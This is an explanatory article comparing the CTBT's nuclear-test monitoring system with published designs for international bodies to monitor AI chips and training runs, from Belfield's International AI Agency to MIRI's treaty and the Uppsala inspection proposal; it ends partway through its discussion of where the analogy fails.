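# Published designs for international bodies to monitor AI compute and training runs

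## What does the nuclear-test-ban monitoring system do, and what would an AI counterpart watch?

Since 2023, think tanks, academics and campaign groups have published designs for international bodies that would monitor the computing power behind advanced AI. In some, states would register their AI chips with an international office. In others, firms would report their largest projects to one, or inspectors would check what a data centre is computing. No government is publicly known to have set up such a body.

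A working system of roughly this kind exists for nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1996, bans every nuclear explosion. An organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, gathers readings from about three hundred stations worldwide that would pick up a violation. Some designs for AI monitoring cite it as a model. How good a model it is depends on what there is to watch in AI, and on what happens in Vienna when a station records something odd.

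### What there is to watch in AI

A current AI model is a file of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. Its developers start with random values and run a program that feeds the model data, usually text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts all the numbers slightly to improve the next prediction. Repeating this over trillions of words produces a useful model. The whole computation is called a training run.

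Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and the largest runs of recent years took more than 10²⁶ by outside estimates.

A run of that size needs a building full of chips. Nvidia's H100, a processor made for AI work, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. If each reaches 40% of that speed, a single H100 would need about 8,000 years to do 10²⁶ FLOP. Finishing in 100 days would take nearly 30,000 of them, which draw about 20 megawatts, not including cooling. Because the chips have to exchange intermediate results constantly, developers normally put them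 in one data centre, or in a few with very fast links between them.

In this field, "compute" means both this processing power and the chips that supply it. Because chips differ in speed, people usually count them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same processing speed. A compute threshold is an amount of FLOP, or a number of chips, above which a rule applies. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer has to notify the European Commission.

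The main reason to watch chips, rather than the data and algorithms that matter just as much to the result, is that chips are physical objects. Anyone can copy a dataset or a training method in seconds without leaving a trace that an outsider could count. A chip has a serial number and an owner, sits in one place at a time, and needs electricity. Very few firms can make the advanced ones. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. A regulator trying to locate the world's compute can therefore start from a short list of suppliers.

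The drawback is that compute is only a proxy for what people worry about, which is what a model can do. As algorithms improve, developers can train equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed threshold catches fewer of them each year. The chips that train models can also run finished ones for customers, and counting chips doesn't show which they are doing. Chips are also small enough to smuggle. They are still worth monitoring, but a body that only counted them would know much less about AI than the test-ban organization in Vienna knows about nuclear explosions.

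Four more terms recur in the designs. A declaration is a formal statement by a state or firm of what it owns or is doing, which others may check. A registry is a maintained record of chips, data centres, training runs or models and who is responsible for them. Monitoring is the continuing collection of data on an activity. Verification is the use of monitoring data, inspections and other evidence to judge whether a party is keeping an agreement.

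### One signal, from the ground to a vote

The CTBT's stations form the International Monitoring System (IMS), for which the treaty specifies four kinds of sensor (CTBTO, 2023).

| Technology | What it records | Planned stations |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Vibrations in the ground | 170 (50 primary, 120 auxiliary) |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles in the air, and at some stations radioactive gases | 80 |
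| Infrasound | Pressure waves in the air too low for people to hear | 60 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 |

That makes 321 stations, and the 16 laboratories that analyse the radionuclide samples bring the total to 337 facilities. By the end of June 2025, host states and the organisation had installed 301 of the stations, and 292 were certified, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

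Seismic stations are the first to detect an underground event, whose waves reach other continents within about a quarter of an hour. The 50 primary stations send their readings to Vienna continuously over a closed network of satellite and land links. The 120 auxiliary stations send theirs on request from Vienna when an event needs closer study.

The readings go to the International Data Centre (IDC), the CTBTO office that receives, processes and distributes them. Software picks out the signals, groups those from different stations that seem to belong to one event, and uses their arrival times to estimate where and when it happened. Analysts then review the results, and the IDC publishes them to member states as lists and bulletins of events, with the uncertainty of each estimate. It also screens the events, marking those that look natural or at least non-nuclear. For example, a shock from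 50 kilometres down is marked as natural because nobody can bury a bomb that deep. A shallow event with weak surface waves is harder to rule out as an explosion. The screened bulletin gives a score for how well each event meets the screening criteria, but no verdict on whether it was a nuclear test.

According to CTBTO, the system produces about 14 terabytes of data a year, which would fit on one large hard drive. Each member state receives and analyses the data from Vienna through a national data centre, which in Jamaica is the Earthquake Unit at the University of the West Indies. Some countries have decades of experience with this analysis and others have none, so CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative* has provided training since 2022, along with computer systems for the poorest states. A state can also give the IDC its own screening rules and receive bulletins filtered by those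 rules, free of charge.

The state then has to decide whether it suspects a test. It can add evidence from satellites or from seismometers outside the network; arms-control treaties call such intelligence tools "national technical means". If it does suspect a test, the treaty encourages it to seek clarification before making an accusation. It can ask the other state, which has 48 hours to reply, or go through the organisation's Director-General or its Executive Council of 51 member states. It is unclear how states would use this stage. Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a study for the London verification group VERTIC, found that it had received far less attention than the sensors and the inspections. They warn that a formal request for clarification is very public, and that a state could misuse that publicity.

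The suspicious state does not have to go through this stage at all. It can request an on-site inspection, a visit by an international team to the place where the event happened, and from then on the clock runs in hours:

- Within 2 hours the Director-General acknowledges the request, within 6 hours passes it to the accused state, and within 24 hours sends it to all members.
- The accused state has 72 hours to explain itself.
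- Within 96 hours of receiving the request the Executive Council votes. An inspection needs at least 30 of the 51 votes, so an abstention does the same work as a no.
- Within six days of the request the team has to reach the country's border.

The team may have up to 40 members, none of them a national of the requesting or the inspected state. It may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days, and for 70 more if the Council agrees. The inspected state may shield installations unrelated to the suspicion. After 25 days the inspectors submit a progress report, and the inspection continues unless a majority of the Council stops it. At the end they report their findings, and the Council considers whether any state has broken the treaty and whether the request was an abuse. A state that made a frivolous request may have to pay for the preparations or temporarily lose its right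 to request inspections.

Nobody has ever carried out a real inspection of this kind, because that part of the treaty is not yet available, so the CTBTO rehearses instead. Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that about 250 experts met in the Namibian desert in November 2026 for the third full exercise, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, described the set-up to Kommersant's correspondent Черненко in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*. The scenario's writers plant physical evidence in the landscape, but no nuclear material. One group plays the inspectors, another the inspected state, and others the states that asked for the inspection.

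According to the US National Academy of Sciences, which Chalmers and Wingo cite, a state that wanted to be 90% sure of evading the seismic network would have to keep an underground explosion below the equivalent of 100 tons of conventional explosive. The Hiroshima bomb was equivalent to around 15,000 tons. The sensors cannot always prove from a distance that an explosion was nuclear, so the treaty also provides for radionuclide stations and, as a last resort, inspectors.

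### Six features to hold the AI designs against

Six features of this system matter for the comparison with AI. The treaty text or a CTBTO document supports each one, though several are narrower than a short summary suggests.

1. The sensors stand on members' territory and meet a common standard. Under Article IV the host state owns and operates its stations, while the CTBTO's permanent expert staff, the Technical Secretariat, has authority over the network. The Protocol binds hosts to technical requirements in shared manuals and lets the staff in to check the equipment. An AI equivalent might be a standard metering device in every large data centre, which the data centre's own country would run and the international staff could examine.

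2. Data flow continuously to one centre. Read strictly, the Protocol demands an uninterrupted feed only from the 50 primary seismic stations. Auxiliary stations answer requests, and radionuclide stations deliver measurements of air samples. Nor is "continuous" the same as complete. In 2024, by CTBTO's figures, the share of data available from certified stations averaged about 88% for the primary seismic network and 98% for infrasound. An AI body that collected a form from each firm once a year would lack this feature; one that received usage logs from data centres around the clock would have it.

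3. All members receive all the data. Article IV obliges the Technical Secretariat to give every member equal access to everything it stores, raw readings included, and this is probably the most unusual thing about the system. Chalmers and Wingo contrast it with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose agreements with states forbid it to pass on what it learns under them. There are limits. Members have to treat confidential material as confidential, and what a state learns through its own satellites it may keep to itself.

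4. The staff do not rule on violations. The Protocol provides that IDC products leave "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" to member states. At the Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, inspectors report non-compliance to the head of the agency, who passes the report to its governing board. Under the treaty that bans chemical weapons, too, the secretariat has to tell the member states of its doubts. In the CTBT the member states do the accusing as well as the judging.

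5. Any member may request an inspection. Article IV gives each the right to ask, whatever its size or wealth, but a request is all it can make alone. The inspection itself depends on those 30 votes.

6. The system runs before the treaty is in force. Article IV requires that the whole verification system be ready on the day the treaty takes effect, which means that somebody has to build it beforehand. The signatories gave the job to a Preparatory Commission, which they founded with the CTBT States Signatories' *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996), less than two months after the treaty opened for signature. When people say "the CTBTO" today they mean this commission and its provisional staff. It operates the stations and the data centre provisionally and already sends the results to the signatories. On-site inspections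 are the exception, since nobody can invoke one until the treaty takes effect.

An AI design may have good reason to depart from some items on this list, so a high score doesn't prove quality. One important difference is that the test ban forbids a single kind of event outright, however small, so its sensors look for something that should never happen, whereas training an AI model is lawful and thousands of people do it every day. Unless it bans large runs altogether, an AI body would have to sort permitted runs from those above a threshold, which requires knowing what the permitted ones look like. That pushes designers towards declarations and registries, which the CTBT barely has. Chalmers and Wingo point out that the treaty contains no routine duties to declare, report or accept inspections. The nearest thing to a declaration is a voluntary notice that a mine or quarry is about to set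 off a large conventional blast, so that nobody mistakes it for a nuclear test.

### Why the treaty is still not in force

By the end of August 2026, 188 states had signed the CTBT and 179 had ratified it, according to *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (Gungor, 2026). The treaty, adopted in 1996, has not taken effect. It does so only 180 days after ratification by all 44 states it names, which took part in the final negotiations in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Thirty-five of them have ratified it.

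The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine countries whose ratification the treaty still needs. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) explains that Russia did this to put itself on the same footing as the United States. The US Senate had voted the treaty down in 1999, and the first Trump administration declared that it would not seek ratification. The Biden administration officially changed that position, with no practical result. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he intended to resume American nuclear testing. He accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny.

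The treaty does not allow the ratification requirement to be waived for any of the 44 listed states, so any one of them can keep it out of force for everyone. States that have ratified may hold conferences to speed up entry into force, and had held thirteen by 2023, but these conferences can only look for lawful ways to encourage the remaining states to ratify. Because the treaty is not in force, the Executive Council that would vote on inspections has never met.

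The monitoring has held up better than the treaty. Russia hosts 32 of the 337 facilities, and the last of the 32 came into service in December 2023, shortly after Russia withdrew its ratification. In November 2026, Floyd told Chernenko that Russia was still running its stations and sending their data to Vienna.

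## Which monitoring bodies have been proposed, and what is each for?

The nuclear test ban gave its monitors a single rule to check, but designers of an AI monitoring body must also choose the rule, and the published designs differ widely. Some propose a body that checks whether each country regulates its AI companies properly. Others propose one that polices a limit on the size of training runs. A few propose only a reliable record of the world's AI chips or models, or a way for rival powers to warn each other. Most of the other design choices follow from this one. For example, a body that polices a worldwide ban needs inspectors and a way to decide on accusations, while one that publishes facts can work without either.

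According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of which technical controls already work, the international proposals are still at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage". They depend on tools that nobody can yet supply at the quality enforcement would need, such as meters inside chips that count operations and cryptographic proofs that a training run followed the rules. This description fits the most ambitious designs, but several others start with paperwork and visiting inspectors and add special hardware later.

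### Certifying that countries regulate their AI companies

In mid-2023 the UN Secretary-General and the Pope were among those who called for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The calls came with little detail. Belfield (2024), a researcher at Cambridge, set out to supply it in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. His International AI Agency would have the same three tasks as the IAEA: writing safety standards, checking that countries and companies keep to them, and spreading the benefits of the technology. He doesn't want the agency to hold AI back. It would promote advanced AI as well as police it, as the IAEA does with nuclear power.

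Belfield outlines five steps that build on what governments were already doing in 2024, rather than a founding treaty. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test new models, would test the next generation and then pool their methods. The international AI summits, which began in Britain in 2023, would turn shared practice into standards, perhaps with a permanent secretariat to continue the work between meetings. Next would come comparisons of what companies publish with what they had promised, and trials of remote monitoring that reveals nothing about the content of a computation. The last step is data centre inspections, which Belfield would limit to the largest sites. Inspectors might check a few randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment.

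The agency's leverage would come from a separate Secure Chips Agreement. Belfield takes the idea from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. Members would refuse to sell the most advanced AI chips in quantity to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A country that later complied could buy again. He thinks the threat would work because chips go out of date within a few years, so countries could not rely on stockpiles for long, and because the key companies are in only five places: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The restriction would affect few buyers, since fewer than one chip in 400,000 is of this kind, according to an estimate he helped to make. Here too he would introduce the measures gradually, starting with a registry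 of advanced chips, then adding audits of the firms that handle them, then security features in the hardware. Members would begin to withhold chips from countries outside the agency only in the final step.

Critics of the nuclear comparison have raised three objections, which Belfield tries to answer. The first is that governments agreed in 1957 on how dangerous nuclear technology was but have no such agreement about AI. He replies that independent tests of new models will supply the missing evidence. The second is that AI is software, which nobody can weigh or seal like uranium. He agrees that this is true of a finished model, but points out that training one takes enormous, expensive buildings. The third is that the IAEA itself is a failure, and he answers that most assessments find the opposite. The reply about software matters most for a monitoring body, and it holds only while training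 stays concentrated in a few places. Belfield accepts this, and thinks the case for all his institutions would be much weaker if developers learned to spread training over many sites or came to need far less compute.

Belfield expected an agency of American allies without China, partly because Beijing objects to the chip export controls on which his proposal builds. Such an agency could reassure the allies about one another, but it would have nobody inside China, the other leading AI power. The politics look harder now than when he wrote, because one of the national regimes he meant to harmonise is gone. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order that made developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

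Robert Trager and colleagues had proposed a related body a year earlier, an International AI Organisation for civilian AI. By Belfield's account, it would certify jurisdictions, whereas his own agency would look at individual companies and data centres. It is modelled on the UN agencies for civil aviation and shipping and on the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews countries' laws against money laundering. The aviation agency audits how a country supervises its airlines and leaves the airlines themselves to the national authority. Certifying jurisdictions takes a much smaller staff and gives foreigners much less access to company secrets, but the international body learns only what the national regulator is able and willing to tell it. Belfield sees the two approaches as points on a spectrum, and his own early steps, which rely mostly on national institutes, are close to Trager's approach.

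In their survey of such proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten put the compute threshold that Trager and colleagues suggest at 10²⁴ FLOP. Belfield uses about 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which several governments had set their own thresholds by 2024. Scholefield and her co-authors found that proposed international agreements generally set lower thresholds than national laws.

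The IAEA is not the only organisation that designers have copied: a proposal from Uppsala takes the test-ban system as its model.

### Enforcing a ceiling on training runs

The agency Belfield proposes would help companies train large models safely. Another proposal would have governments ban training models above a certain size, on the grounds that nobody can yet do so safely.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) gives the full text of a proposed Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, which Scholefield et al. credit to both Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. States would prohibit all civilian and military AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and information security rules. GPT-3, at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would fall in this regulated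 range, while GPT-4, which Belfield puts at 2 × 10²⁵, would be at 20 times the prohibition threshold. The treaty defines FLOP as operations in a 32-bit number format, but developers now do most training in shorter formats, so on a literal reading much of their work would not count.

Miotti's treaty is an unfinished design for a monitoring body. States would report how much advanced hardware they have and where, but only to "relevant international authorities", which the text does not name. They would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. Article VI commits the parties only to negotiate in good faith about an agency to verify compliance, so the treaty, unlike the test ban, could enter into force without one.

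The agency would have unusually wide powers. It would verify compliance, adjust both thresholds and do its own research on powerful AI. It could also lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. Miotti, Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis had proposed a similar idea in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), whose consortium would be the only body allowed to develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scholefield and her co-authors list two related proposals. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty reserves runs above 10²³ FLOP for a joint laboratory and forbids anyone to exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a joint laboratory for models above a "tolerable" level of risk, which they define without a number. These laboratories would build AI rather than monitor it, but each would need a monitoring body to check that no rival was secretly doing a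 large training run.

The most detailed published proposal for a monitoring body is in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. The draft is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that artificial superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty's drafters say they are not experts in international law and that its numbers are guesses.

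MIRI's drafters noticed the problem that Miotti left open. When the NPT came into force in 1970 the IAEA had existed for more than a decade, so the treaty could simply hand it the work. AI has no such agency, and their treaty therefore creates one, the International Superintelligence Agency. MIRI gives it three organs:

- A Conference of the Parties, in which every member state has one vote. It meets at least once a year, sets policy, adopts the budget and elects part of the Executive Council.
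- An Executive Council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have seats, and the conference elects the other ten for two years at a time, with a fair spread of regions.
- A Technical Secretariat under a Director-General, with divisions for tracking chips, checking how their owners use them, controlling research and four other jobs.

The bodies have the same names as those in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), but the Council is less than a third of the size and can act more easily. A majority can approve a challenge inspection, which is an on-site inspection on suspicion. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough if "majority" means a majority of those present. The CTBT requires 30 of 51. The permanent members of the UN Security Council have no veto over the proposed Council's decisions, which they may not like.

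The Director-General can change the treaty's thresholds immediately if waiting would be dangerous, and the change lasts 30 days unless the Council extends it. The head of the test-ban organization in Vienna has no equivalent power. A compute threshold needs quick changes more than the test ban does because it becomes less effective as algorithms improve.

The agency would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, and the agency could refuse or pause them. Smaller runs would not be restricted. To prevent hidden large runs, all groups of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to move to declared facilities, where the agency would monitor them. This threshold fits the other limits fairly well, since MIRI's researchers estimate that 16 H100s can do 10²² FLOP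 in about a week. At that speed, they would need two years without a break to reach 10²⁴.

MIRI's technical governance team has since reworked the text as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper keeps the thresholds, the 16-chip limit and much of the wording, but its latest version replaces the agency with a coalition led by the United States and China.

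| | Draft treaty | Agreement, latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly of all members | Conference of the Parties, one vote each | None among the organs |
| Executive Council | 15 members, majority votes | The US and China at first, each with a veto over the technical body's proposals |
| Expert staff | Technical Secretariat, part of a new agency | Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates the work of the member states |
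| Who monitors the declared chips | The agency | The member states, with the technical body coordinating |
| Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | May go ahead if the agency stays silent for 30 days and does not ask for more time | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the spot, and may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Who pays | All members, on a scale based on the UN's | The members of the Executive Council |

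Scher and colleagues defend the change as realistic, arguing that the United States and China are the centres of AI development, that no agreement works without both, and that each will trust its own verification more than anyone else's. They cite as precedents the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, such as START, under which each side checked the other. The smaller council can also change the rules faster. Other countries would still have to obey those rules, with less say than under the draft treaty. The Council may invite selected states into its discussions and may later admit new members, but only the two founders are guaranteed seats.

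The agreement would restrict research on better training methods as well as compute, and one division of the technical body would enforce the research restrictions. The halt is meant to last until researchers can build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades, and the paper argues that a limit on FLOP alone would not hold that long. It uses an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third every year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need permission to train it. Members could respond to a violation with sanctions and, if those failed, with other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project.

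Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal demands a lot. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, so many companies have already exceeded the proposed ceiling. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and suggest that governments begin with transparency and confidence-building measures. Readers who don't share their view of superintelligence will find the research controls hard to accept. But the proposed bodies would also work with a higher threshold and without those controls, so the design is useful even to people who disagree with its purpose.

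*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments halt large training runs on command. Joep Meindertsma of the campaign organisation PauseAI is a co-author. The scheme is built around points at which governments can control compute, and it covers organisation in much less detail than MIRI's does. Some controls would be built into the chips, which could block computation beyond a set number of FLOP or stop working when a licence expires. Others would make chips traceable through a global registry, records of successive owners and identity checks on buyers. The rest are legal, such as export controls, licences and quotas for chip factories.

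The proposal compares its scheme to a tax system, in which the tax code sets what people owe, employers withhold the money from wages before anyone can spend it, and auditors later look for cheats. In a compute regime, a licence that a chip needs in order to run would serve the same purpose as withholding. By this comparison, the CTBTO, which monitors for nuclear tests, has only the auditors, because no authority can stop a bomb test by withholding anything.

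Al Ramiah and her co-authors give more thought than most to keeping a compute threshold up to date. In their proposal, the Pause Button, an expert panel would meet regularly and run a standard set of ability tests on new models. If a model reached a given score with less compute than any before it, the panel would lower the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals measure by measure, and Koopmanschap also co-wrote the Pause Button paper. Its tables list no Pause Button measures for finding hidden facilities. This gap matters because a registry covers only the chips that people enter in it.

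The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues recommend in their survey, would require developers above a compute threshold to pass audits of their models, their information security and how they run the company, but would not ban them automatically. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. Such a network already had eleven members in 2024, by Belfield's count, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU. Belfield also wanted to build on it, but more slowly and without giving it the power to stop developers.

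This design depends on the audits, and the survey gives good reasons to worry about them. Small changes in the wording of a test can change a model's score, and nobody can think of every dangerous ability in advance. The British institute has said that its tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, cited in the survey, argues that a model failing a test for a dangerous skill is probably harmless in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that answers biology questions well, for example, may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. An international network that wanted to halt a project costing billions would have to defend its decision with evidence of this quality, unless the treaty required the developer to produce evidence that its model is safe, as Miotti and Wasil argue it should.

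The institutes are also national bodies, so a pause would hold only if the developer's home country made the network's decision binding under its own law. The governments most likely to face such a decision are those with the largest AI companies.

### Keeping records and giving warning

A body that only gathers facts requires much less of governments, so it is easier to join than those in the previous group. In 2023 the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, in New York, published a proposal by Geoff Mulgan and colleagues for a Global AI Observatory. The observatory would be modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments and leaves policy to them. It would keep a registry of the AI systems with the largest effects on society and a database of incidents, and it would publish an annual report. It would not support any limit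 on training, so a country could report to it honestly and still train whatever it liked.

Two other proposals focus on compute. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a compute consortium, and OHGOOD is a design for a chip register run by a non-profit. A non-profit can start work without waiting for a treaty, but it cannot make anyone report unless a government gives it that power. Otherwise, the register's value would depend on chip owners seeing some advantage in being listed. Belfield's registry would give countries a reason to join, because those that stay outside would eventually lose access to new chips.

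Daley's August 2026 reference case covers only the United States and China, and its purpose is for each to warn the other. Rivals can want such warnings without agreeing on any limit, as Washington and Moscow did when they set up their hotline in 1963. The proposal by Scher and colleagues also begins with the two leading AI powers, but it requires both to agree to stop. Miotti's proposed ban includes a warning system, with a hotline between national leaders and a requirement that states report evidence of dangerous AI development to each other. Developers would have to report what they know through a similar channel.

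### Methods without an institution

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, an AI agreement needs rules, an institution to apply them and technical means to check compliance. Much of the best work since 2023 deals only with the technical means. Four of the eight proposals they compared describe verification methods without a complete agreement: those by Wasil and colleagues (2024), Scher and Thiergart (first published in November 2024), Baker and colleagues (2025), and Harack and colleagues (2025).

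The proposals emphasise different monitoring methods. Wasil and colleagues rely mainly on inspections and intelligence. They would send inspectors to chip factories as well as data centres, follow illegal chip sales and suspicious payments, and study satellite images. Baker and colleagues focus more on the data centre itself, using tamper-proof cameras, sensors on and off the chips, and inspectors who repeat part of a declared computation to see whether they get the same result. Harack and colleagues combine both kinds of inspection with chips that need a licence to work. Scher and Thiergart's catalogue is the longest, with about a hundred measures. Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their controls from it.

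Koopmanschap and Barten sort all these measures by three tasks: keeping new chips from disappearing on their way from the factory, finding existing chips that owners have not declared, and making sure that declared chips do nothing forbidden. The eight proposals devote most of their measures to declared chips, although Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden chips to defeat a regime first as thresholds fall. Nearly all eight include a registry of chip locations, and nearly all include on-site inspectors. Since the same few measures recur under very different institutions, governments could test many of them before deciding who should be in charge.

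### The designs side by side

| Design | Author and year | Purpose | Legal form and main organs | Rule it would serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency with Secure Chips Agreement | Belfield, 2024 | Set and check safety standards, spread benefits, keep advanced chips from countries that fail | Agency that grows out of national institutes and AI summits, plus an export agreement | National regulation of training runs from about 10²⁶ FLOP |
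| International AI Organisation | Trager and colleagues, 2023 | Certify that countries oversee civilian AI properly | International organisation on the pattern of those for aviation and shipping | Common oversight standards, with a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence | Miotti, 2023 | Stop large training runs until they are safe | Treaty with a yearly conference; members still have to negotiate the agency | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, regulation above 10²¹ |
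| International Superintelligence Agency | MIRI, 2025 | Prevent superintelligence | Treaty with a conference, a council of 15 and a technical secretariat | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, advance reports above 10²² |
| Coalition under the MIRI agreement | Scher and colleagues, 2025, later revised | Prevent superintelligence | Agreement with a US-China council and a technical body | The same thresholds, with written approval above 10²² |
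| Compute Pause Button | Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | Be able to halt large runs | Framework of chip controls, a registry and licences | A compute threshold that experts revise |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Pause development that auditors find too risky | Treaty; a network of AI safety institutes | Mandatory audits above a compute threshold |
| Global AI Observatory | Mulgan and colleagues, for the Carnegie Council, 2023 | Give governments reliable facts about AI | Observatory on the pattern of the climate panel | None |
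| Compute consortium | Centre for Future Generations | Record and inform | Consortium | None |
| OHGOOD | OHGOOD | Keep a register of AI chips | Non-profit organisation | None |
| US-China reference case | Daley, 2026 | Reciprocal warning | Arrangement between two states | Warning the other side |

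## Which proposals take the test-ban system as their model?

As of late 2026, only one published design for an AI monitoring body appears to name the test-ban organisation in Vienna as its model, though there may be less visible ones. That design takes up a few paragraphs of a blog post. One other proposal draws on the history of the test ban but doesn't copy its monitoring network. Most designers who want a precedent use the IAEA, and some add the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

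### The Uppsala proposal

In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden, held a two-day "research sprint" on AI for about 60 arms-control professionals, young researchers and students. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June post that came out of the sprint, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari ask what kind of inspectors an AI treaty would need. They set aside whether the United States and China would sign one.

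The evidence is the centre's database of arms-control agreements, which holds 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. A mechanism is a way of checking on the parties, such as a right to inspect a factory. States can carry out inspections themselves, as the United States did when it kept thirty people beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years. A treaty can also create its own inspectorate, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, or assign inspections to an existing organisation, as the NPT did with the IAEA.

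Who carries out inspections varies with the number of parties to a treaty. In bilateral treaties, the two states inspect each other in 95% of cases and an institution does so in 4.9%. In multilateral treaties the institutional share is 47.4%, about ten times as high. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that two states can manage mutual inspections but hundreds of them are hard to coordinate, and that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politics. The figures are a weaker precedent for institutional inspectors in a multilateral AI treaty than the strong one they see, because more than half of the multilateral cases had no institutional inspectors. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for instance, lets its members inspect one another's stations. Also, 4.9% of at most 99 mechanisms is no more than four, so reading two or three clauses differently would change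 the tenfold ratio considerably.

The second finding concerns national technical means, such as satellites. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with these tools come from bilateral treaties, as do all seven that forbid hiding things from them. Article IV of the CTBT, a multilateral treaty, also tells members not to interfere with one another's national technical means. Perhaps the database codes that clause differently, or leaves the treaty out because it is not in force. The paper predicts that states will do some AI monitoring themselves, for example by tracking power use and chip sales. It says a multilateral treaty that forbade interference with such monitoring would be novel, but the CTBT is a precedent.

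The most important finding for the design is that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. The post gives two examples, the IAEA's cameras and seals and the CTBTO's 337 facilities. It concludes from this finding that an AI body should monitor compute continuously and keep on-site inspections as the backstop. But both examples are nuclear, and nuclear material and explosions produce signals that instruments can detect. The database can show that international bodies favour remote monitoring where it works, but not that it would work on a data centre.

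The post's database counts are useful, because much of the writing on AI treaties argues from one or two favourite precedents. They can't show which arrangements succeed, because the database records what negotiators wrote down, and a clause that never caught a violator counts as much as one that did. Most of the percentages come without the numbers behind them, and a blog post has no room for coding rules. The post's conclusion that the historical record "already points to the architecture" goes further than its data.

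They are more careful about where the analogy fails:

- **Dual use.** Sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors would have to judge whether an ability is dangerous, which is harder than testing for a substance.
- **Staff.** IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also makes its people leave after seven years, which already costs it expertise.
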